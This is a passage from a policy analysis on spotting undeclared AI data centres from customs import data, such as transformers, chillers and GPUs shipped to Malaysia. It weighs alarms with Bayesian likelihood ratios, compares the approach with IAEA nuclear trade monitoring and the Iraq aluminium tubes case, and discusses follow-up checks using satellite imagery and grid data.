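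Completing the test for Johor would require knowing each site's supply agreement date, contracted load and connection voltage, and who made and bought its transformers. The most promising sources are Tenaga's tender awards and the developers' loan documents.

### Chip factories, solar farms and local manufacturers

If imports of large transformers did jump in 2024, data centres would be only one of several possible causes. Imports of machinery for particular industries rose by 9.2 billion ringgit (about $2 billion) that year. Some of that was probably equipment for chip factories, since Malaysia has a large chip industry. These factories run day and night and need chilled air and dependable power, so they buy much the same transformers and chillers as data centres.

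Solar farms and grid works would also add to the imports. Every 500 MW of solar capacity needs about 530 MVA of large transformers to connect it, more than half as much as Nusajaya. An analyst could list the factories, solar farms and substations that opened each year, estimate their transformer capacity and subtract it from the imports. The remainder would be a better measure of data centre demand, though errors in the estimates could easily be as large as the demand from one campus.

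The opposite problem is that import data miss equipment made in Malaysia. The country exported 7.4 billion ringgit of heating and cooling equipment in 2024, nearly four-fifths as much as it imported. Some of this was foreign equipment passing through, but exports on that scale suggest large local factories. Many probably make household air conditioners, which are no use to a data centre. If some also make large chillers, a developer in Johor could cool a campus without importing any.

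The same goes for electrical panels. In 2023, Malaysia exported $1.59 billion of switchboards and control panels under heading 8537 and imported $904 million, according to TrendEconomy. Many of these are probably controls for industrial machines, but a country that builds this many panels can presumably supply a good part of a data centre's low-voltage switchgear.

Export figures are little help in judging whether Malaysia makes large transformers. Exports were close to zero in 2019, but a factory that sold only to Tenaga would have exported nothing. Malaysia charges a 5% duty on transformers of 15 to 20 MVA, with lower rates under trade agreements, which gives any local manufacturer a little protection. If local factories make the smaller units and foreign suppliers make the largest, import figures for transformers above 30 MVA could still be used to detect data centres. Imports of transformer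 parts and of the special steel used in the cores would help to show whether local production had grown.

### Servers and AI chips

Server imports attracted far more attention. Taiwan makes many of the world's AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia at $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Any reasonable threshold would have caught the jump to $402 million, although an unusually quiet March 2023 may exaggerate it.

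Shipments of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, followed a similar path. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports $1.12 billion in January 2025, about eight times as much as a year earlier, and $2.74 billion in April. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024. These figures are for Malaysian imports but come from the Taiwanese government, so they presumably show what Taiwan shipped. TrendForce's figure for Taiwan's computer exports in March 2025, $2.4 billion, is 28% higher than Tom's Hardware's, perhaps because the two count different products.

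In the available figures, server shipments from Taiwan had clearly jumped by March 2024, while imports of power equipment under heading 8504 were still flat seven months later. Power equipment reaches a building site before servers do, and it also rose first in the American figures. The most likely reason for the different order in Malaysia is that heading 8504 is too broad to show the transformers that did arrive.

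This is largely because GPUs cost far more than the transformers needed to supply them. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, the GPUs shipped from January to April 2025 were worth as much as about 206,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 340 MW with their cooling. The large transformers for that load would cost $11–21 million, so the chips cost 300 to 600 times as much. A boom that multiplies chip imports may therefore barely change transformer imports.

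An alarm based on the March 2024 shipments would have come about a year before the surge made headlines in spring 2025. It would have preceded first power at Nusajaya by up to eight months, but followed groundbreaking there by nine or ten. Whether that counts as advance warning depends on when Johor's growth became widely known. The list of builds still gives no public date for Nusajaya, and Malaysian data centres were already attracting heavy investment in 2023.

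An alarm triggered by server imports would also have been hard to interpret, because imports could have risen without a working data centre in Malaysia. When the April figures came out, some commentators worried that traders were using Malaysia to move restricted Nvidia chips to China. Others suggested that buyers were stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned American limit on chip exports.

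Server factories are a third possibility, and several are in Johor. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn began mass production at a server rack plant there in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. The American company Super Micro began shipping from new facilities in Johor at the end of 2024, which can make up to 5,000 racks a month. Assuming each rack draws 40 kW, a month's output at full capacity would use 200 MW, and the facilities could fill all of Nusajaya in about ten weeks. If they are running near capacity, most of their racks must therefore be going elsewhere.

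Malaysia's exports fit this explanation. In December 2025, Malaysia sold the United States 73% more electrical and electronic products than a year earlier, an increase of 8.6 billion ringgit. Some of the increase may be chips and other electronics, but some is probably finished servers. Subtracting exports of servers from imports of servers and parts would give a better estimate of what stays in the country. Smuggled chips would still distort the estimate, because traders would not declare them correctly when exporting them.

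Ramli's comparison of chip and cooling imports could be useful here if it were applied to the right codes and extended to transformers. But at the prices above, imports of power equipment for several billion dollars of chips might be too small to notice, so a lack of visible transformer imports would not prove that the chips had left Malaysia.

### Why total imports are no help

Electrical and electronic products made up 38.5% of Malaysia's imports in December 2025, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia. Malaysia imported $43 billion of integrated circuits in 2023, about 24 times as much as everything under heading 8504. A 1% change in those circuit imports is worth more than five times the highest estimate for a 1 GW campus's large transformers.

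Official groupings of imports by use are not much better. Imports of capital goods, the equipment that businesses use to produce other things, were 41.5% higher in December 2024 than a year earlier. In December 2025 they were down 11.8%, even though Nusajaya was still expanding.

Small revisions to the totals can also exceed the signal. The first official figure for all imports in 2024 was 604 million ringgit higher than the one in the 2025 bulletin. The difference is only 0.04%, but it amounts to about $130 million, well over the cost of a 1 GW campus's large transformers. The 2025 bulletin could also cause a larger error. Its text gives import growth of 6.2% for the year, while its main table shows a fall of 3.6%, apparently because the table's total leaves out December. A program that read only the table would have wrongly reported a fall in Malaysia's imports.

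Malaysia's total imports reached a record 197.4 billion ringgit in October 2026, 54.4% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026). The increase was worth about $17 billion. Even if all the large transformers for a 1 GW campus had arrived that month, they would have made up less than half a percent of the increase.

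## What the result says about undeclared facilities

A detection rate is the probability of an alarm when a build exists. Someone who has seen an alarm needs to know the probability that a build exists given the alarm. The two probabilities can differ greatly because the second also depends on how common hidden builds are.

### From an alarm to a probability

The calculation is simplest with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false. One chance in 100 is odds of 1 to 99. Let B stand for a hidden build, A for an alarm and the vertical bar for "given":

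P(B and A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

P(no B and A) = P(no B) × P(A | no B)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds of a build once the alarm has gone off:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looked at the import figures, and the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

For illustration, suppose that a hidden build occurs in one of every 100 country-years (one country watched for one year), and that the rule has a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio for an alarm is 6, so an alarm raises the odds of a hidden build from 1:99 to 6:99, a probability of about 6%. If there is no alarm, the ratio is (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44, and the probability falls from 1% to about 0.4%.

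The rule catches most hidden builds, but only about 6% of its alarms are real because hidden builds are rare. In 10,000 country-years there are 100 hidden builds, and the rule catches 60. The other 9,900 country-years produce 990 false alarms, so 60 of the 1,050 alarms are real.

| Hypothetical rule (detection / false alarms) | Likelihood ratio | After an alarm | After no alarm | After an alarm, if 1 in 10 country-years has a build |
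|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 10% | 6 | 6% | 0.4% | 40% |
| 90% / 10% | 9 | 8% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 60% / 2.5% | 24 | 20% | 0.4% | 73% |
| 60% / 1% | 60 | 38% | 0.4% | 87% |
| 20% / 10% | 2 | 2% | 0.9% | 18% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much stronger evidence of an undeclared facility, but it hardly changes how reassuring it is to see no alarm. Seeing no alarm becomes more reassuring only if the detection rate rises.

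The same formula also works with the likelihood ratios estimated earlier for a 1 GW campus that imports all its large transformers in one year. An alarm would raise a starting probability of 1% to between 12% and 27% in Malaysia, to between 2% and 5% in the UAE, and to little more than 1% in Saudi Arabia or the United States. For a 200 MW campus in Malaysia, the same method gives a detection rate of only 4% to 7%, and an alarm would raise the probability to 2% or 3%.

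Nobody knows the true prior, but the number of missing chips gives a rough upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. If they are similar to H100s, which draw about 1 kW each at the server, they would need around 1 GW of IT power, enough for one very large campus or ten sites of 100 MW. Ten sites built over five years across about 190 countries come to roughly one per 100 country-years. The example's prior is therefore close to the highest that the missing chips could support, and it assumes sites much too small for the transformer rule to detect. If all the chips were in one campus, the rule would be more likely to detect it, but the prior would be ten times lower.

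The prior for a particular country can be much higher. If other intelligence already suggests a one in ten chance of a hidden build, an alarm from the 60%/10% rule raises it to four in ten.

### A closer look and an accusation

A government should act on an alarm when the odds of a build exceed the harm from acting wrongly divided by the harm from wrongly doing nothing. That threshold is low when the action is only a closer look. If missing a hidden campus is 100 times as bad as wasting a few weeks of an analyst's time, any probability above about 1% justifies a closer look, and the probability in the example is 6%.

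The workload is also manageable. Applied to 190 countries, the rule would produce about 19 false alarms a year and about one real detection. By comparison, in 2017 nuclear trade analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave about 90 reports to the groups that evaluate states (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018, *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade*).

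An accusation needs much stronger evidence. A government that wants to be 95% sure before it accuses another state of breaking an agreement needs odds of 19 to 1. Reaching that from starting odds of 1 to 99 takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. With a 60% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.03%. Showing that in a backtest, at the confidence level used earlier, would take more than 11,000 build-free country-years without a false alarm, or about 60 years of data from every country in the world. Customs totals therefore can't justify an accusation by themselves, even if the rule performs well in a backtest.

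These results may not support even the 6%. Detecting all four facilities in four countries is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%, and 20 control years without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. At those limits the likelihood ratio is 2.4, so even after a backtest with no errors, an alarm might raise the probability of an undeclared facility only from 1% to 2.3%.

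### Whether the score carries over to hidden sites

These calculations assume that the rates measured on known builds also hold for hidden ones. This is reasonable for the false-alarm rate, which depends on what utilities, factories and airports buy, because a hidden data centre wouldn't change their purchases. The rate might even fall if an agreement required states to declare conventional data centres, which cause some of the false alarms, because analysts could then subtract their equipment.

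The detection rate is much less likely to carry over. The companies behind the known builds had no reason to conceal their purchases. A government hiding a facility might choose smaller sites, buy from its own factories or use equipment it already has, and each of these would make an alarm less likely. The detection rate for known builds is therefore probably an upper bound. If concealment cut the rate in the example from 60% to 20%, an inspector would learn little from either result, because an alarm would raise the probability only to 2% and the absence of one would lower it only to 0.9%.

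An undeclared facility could escape notice just by being small enough. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if the builder actively conceals them, though hiding the largest would be hard. A site at the upper end of that range needs about 100 MW of IT power and $4–8 million of large transformers, which is well within the ordinary variation in imports for every country in the test. Scher and Thiergart write that advances in distributed training will allow many data centres to work as one, which is among their reasons for preferring to track chips.

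Import data are least useful for detecting hidden facilities in China, one of the two powers whose mutual suspicion could bring down an agreement. China imported $135 million of large transformers in 2017, less than the UAE did, so it presumably makes nearly all its own. A hidden Chinese campus might therefore add nothing to the country's imports.

A country that does have to import equipment would find concealment harder than it first appears. Manufacturers have sold large gas turbines years in advance, and a handful of companies supplied the Gulf and US orders described in this report. A buyer would have to mislead one of these companies, or get its help, for several years. This argument is weaker for transformers, because many more companies make them.

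Exporters' records help because a government can falsify its own import statistics but cannot change the records South Korean or Italian customs officers made when the goods left. If exporters recorded eight large transformers and the importing country published three, the gap would be more suspicious than any surge in imports. Some gaps are innocent because goods pass through ports such as Singapore and Dubai, so this comparison needs controls too. It also fails if the exporting state is helping to hide the site.

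Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement stops new chips from escaping control, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. This would help inspectors, because they would be using old import records to find sites that already exist. The UAE's delay of more than a year in publishing its figures would no longer matter, and revised figures would be better than the first estimates. A rule that gave no useful warning of a known campus could still help with that search, so a backtest should also report how many builds the rule catches, however late.

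### How nuclear inspectors use trade data

The idea of monitoring purchases comes partly from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists monitoring purchases of equipment used to build and run data centres as one way to find undeclared ones. The IAEA has monitored the procurement of nuclear goods in a similar way since the early 2000s.

The IAEA began analysing trade for signs of hidden nuclear programmes in earnest after Libya's secret weapons programme came to light in December 2003. The agency had already picked up weak signs of that programme but had not clearly understood whether they were important, according to Tarvainen (2009), in *Unfair Trade*. Tarvainen headed the trade analysis unit that the agency set up in November 2004. In 2006 the agency also began asking states and companies about refused exports and about buyers' enquiries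 that did not lead to a sale. The premise was that a hidden programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market and leaves traces when it does.

By the end of 2007 the IAEA had approached about 20 states for help, all of it voluntary. Under an earlier proposal, its board would have asked every member for export data, refusals and enquiries, but the committee considering it could not agree on any specific recommendation. For data centres, unfilled enquiries to transformer and turbine makers would be especially useful, because they come years before the equipment reaches a port.

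Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how an analyst compares a state's declarations with public trade records, including UN Comtrade, the database that a data centre backtest would use. The analyst checks quantities, dates, locations, and the names of suppliers and recipients. The agency regularly monitors some goods, such as uranium and reactor parts, and looks into others, such as lasers and carbon fibre, case by case. If something doesn't fit, the IAEA questions the state or sends inspectors. *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues, 2021) reports that such analysis influences the type, intensity and frequency of the agency's checks. An odd purchase therefore leads to a question or a visit, which is about what a 6% probability justifies.

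The IAEA also gets reports from exporting states. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The protocol requires a state to report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, including where the buyer intends to use it. Reports are due 60 days after the end of each quarter, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020). The IAEA may therefore learn of a shipment up to five months later, which is slower than monthly customs statistics, but the reports include the intended place of use, which customs totals omit. A similar requirement for large transformers and turbines would remove the main weakness of import data.

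Nuclear analysts have the same trouble with tariff codes. In *Understanding nuclear trade*, Versino, Cojazzi and Contini take the example of pressure transducers, which can measure gas pressure in a uranium enrichment plant but share a six-digit code with ordinary pressure gauges. Controlled models cost around $1,000. The researchers therefore divided the value of each month's trade by the number of items and kept the months in which the average was between $800 and $1,200, which left a short list of shipments worth asking about.

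The same filter would partly work for large transformers. At the prices assumed earlier, a 250 MVA transformer costs $5–10 million and a 12 MVA one less than $500,000, so a month with few shipments and a high average price probably included a very large unit. But a utility pays the same price as a data centre, so the filter can't identify the buyer. Versino and colleagues also mention a problem that could undermine the test in small countries. Statistical offices in the EU and elsewhere treat figures as confidential if they would reveal a single shipment, so they might withhold the value of a lone transformer.

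### The aluminium tubes

Iraq's aluminium tubes are the best-known case of a false conclusion drawn from a real purchase. In 2001 Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes abroad, and officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan. The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 reported that most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, which Iraq was already making from tubes of the same size. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the tubes were for rockets.

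Analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges misjudged the likelihood ratio. They concentrated on whether the tubes could fit a centrifuge and gave too little weight to the probability of the purchase without a centrifuge programme, which is the false-alarm rate. That probability was very high for a country that made such rockets. Libya was the opposite case, because the signal was correct but nobody knew how to weigh it.

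Large transformers are a harder case than the tubes or nuclear equipment because every power station, steelworks and city needs them. The tubes had one obvious innocent use, and much of the equipment on the nuclear export list has few or no buyers outside the nuclear industry. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that public data proved effective in a pilot project at identifying high-risk nuclear trade, but that success may owe a lot to how few other buyers the goods have.

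The IAEA also has declarations to check trade against. When a state has listed its reactors, analysts know roughly what it should be buying and can look for purchases the reactors don't explain. No state currently declares its data centres or substations to an inspectorate, so analysts have to compare imports with past years instead. An agreement could require those declarations. More recently, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model undeclared nuclear facility, including the infrastructure and essential equipment it would need. Inspectors could do the same for an AI campus. A model drawn up by engineers who have seen real contracts would give a much firmer estimate of expected imports.

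### Following up an alarm

An import alarm covers a whole country, so the site would still have to be found. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, imaging the UAE's 84,000 square kilometres once would cost about $1.3 million, and imaging Saudi Arabia once would cost about $32 million. Searching only along transmission lines and around substations would be far cheaper, because a campus of hundreds of megawatts has to connect to the grid unless it generates its own power.

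Images can also help estimate a site's capacity. At Colossus 1, the Memphis utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for a planned substation. A third substation looked about the same size in the images. This suggested another 150 MW, which matched the utility's own statement. An analyst could add up the capacity of a country's new substations, subtract those that serve known customers and see how much is left. The method works less well in the Gulf, where some substations are indoors because of the heat. Thermal images may help there, since a satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

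A row of large cooling towers beside a small building is a further clue. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

Electricity data can show whether a suspicious building runs at full load all night, but a large steady load doesn't prove that the building is an AI data centre. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, and smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. Larger loads have fewer innocent explanations. Parshall estimates that only about fifty American industrial sites average 150 MW or more, all in well-documented industries such as refining,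 steel and chemicals, so inspectors could check them one by one.

Grid data are harder to obtain than satellite images because they normally come from the utility, whereas satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission. Many utilities could do the analysis. Malaysia's Tenaga, for example, detected 5,133 electricity thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025, according to Parshall. But a state that is hiding a site may also control the utility.

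Grid data and import data can each reveal some facilities that the other misses. A campus with its own gas turbines may not appear in the utility's records, but if it buys the turbines abroad, it leaves by far the largest trace in imports. A campus that takes over spare capacity at an old substation may import no large transformers, but the utility can see its load. Wasil and colleagues compare this arrangement to layers of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another.

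If the signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Continuing the hypothetical example, suppose a satellite search finds 90% of hidden builds and wrongly picks out a site in 2% of countries without one, a ratio of 45. If the search finds a candidate, the odds rise from 6:99 to 270:99, or a probability of 73%. Suppose a check of the electricity load then has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, a ratio of 16. A positive result raises the probability to 98%, enough to demand an inspection and perhaps to make an accusation. If the satellite search had found nothing, the probability would have fallen to 0.6%, lower than it was before the import alarm.

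### When two signals are really one

Multiplying the ratios is wrong if the same innocent cause can set off both signals. A new airport or city district, for example, needs both transformers and chillers. Suppose that the import code for each has a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If the two were independent, both would raise an alarm in 36% of country-years with a build and 1% of those without one. That is a ratio of 36, which would raise the probability of a build from 1% to 27%. Now suppose that half of the false transformer alarms come with a false chiller alarm because a building boom caused both. Both codes would then raise an alarm in 5% of country-years without a build. The ratio would drop to about 7 and the probability to 7%, compared with 6% from transformers alone.

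Other pairs overlap even more. An exporter's record and an importer's record of the same transformer confirm that the shipment took place, but they don't show what the buyer wanted it for. A satellite image of a new substation may show the same transformers that caused the alarm. The image usefully shows their location, but neither the substation nor power use through the night would distinguish a data centre from a smelter, which would have both.

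A second signal is most useful when its usual innocent causes differ from those of the first. Most false alarms from transformer imports probably come from power stations and grid works, which don't need rows of chillers beside a windowless hall. A district cooling plant has the chillers, but its load falls when the weather cools. Sources inside a project, such as a construction worker or an equipment supplier, can be wrong for different reasons. Baker and colleagues build their verification scheme around six largely independent layers, three of which rely on people, and treat satellite images and open sources as supplements.

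An analyst can measure the overlap between each pair of signals by counting how often both go off in the same control country-year, one with no build. The analyst can then use that joint rate in the formula instead of assuming independence. This takes many more control years than testing one signal does. Two independent signals with false-alarm rates of 2.5% each would both go off about once in 1,600 control country-years, so even a large set of controls could show only whether the signals coincide much more often than that.
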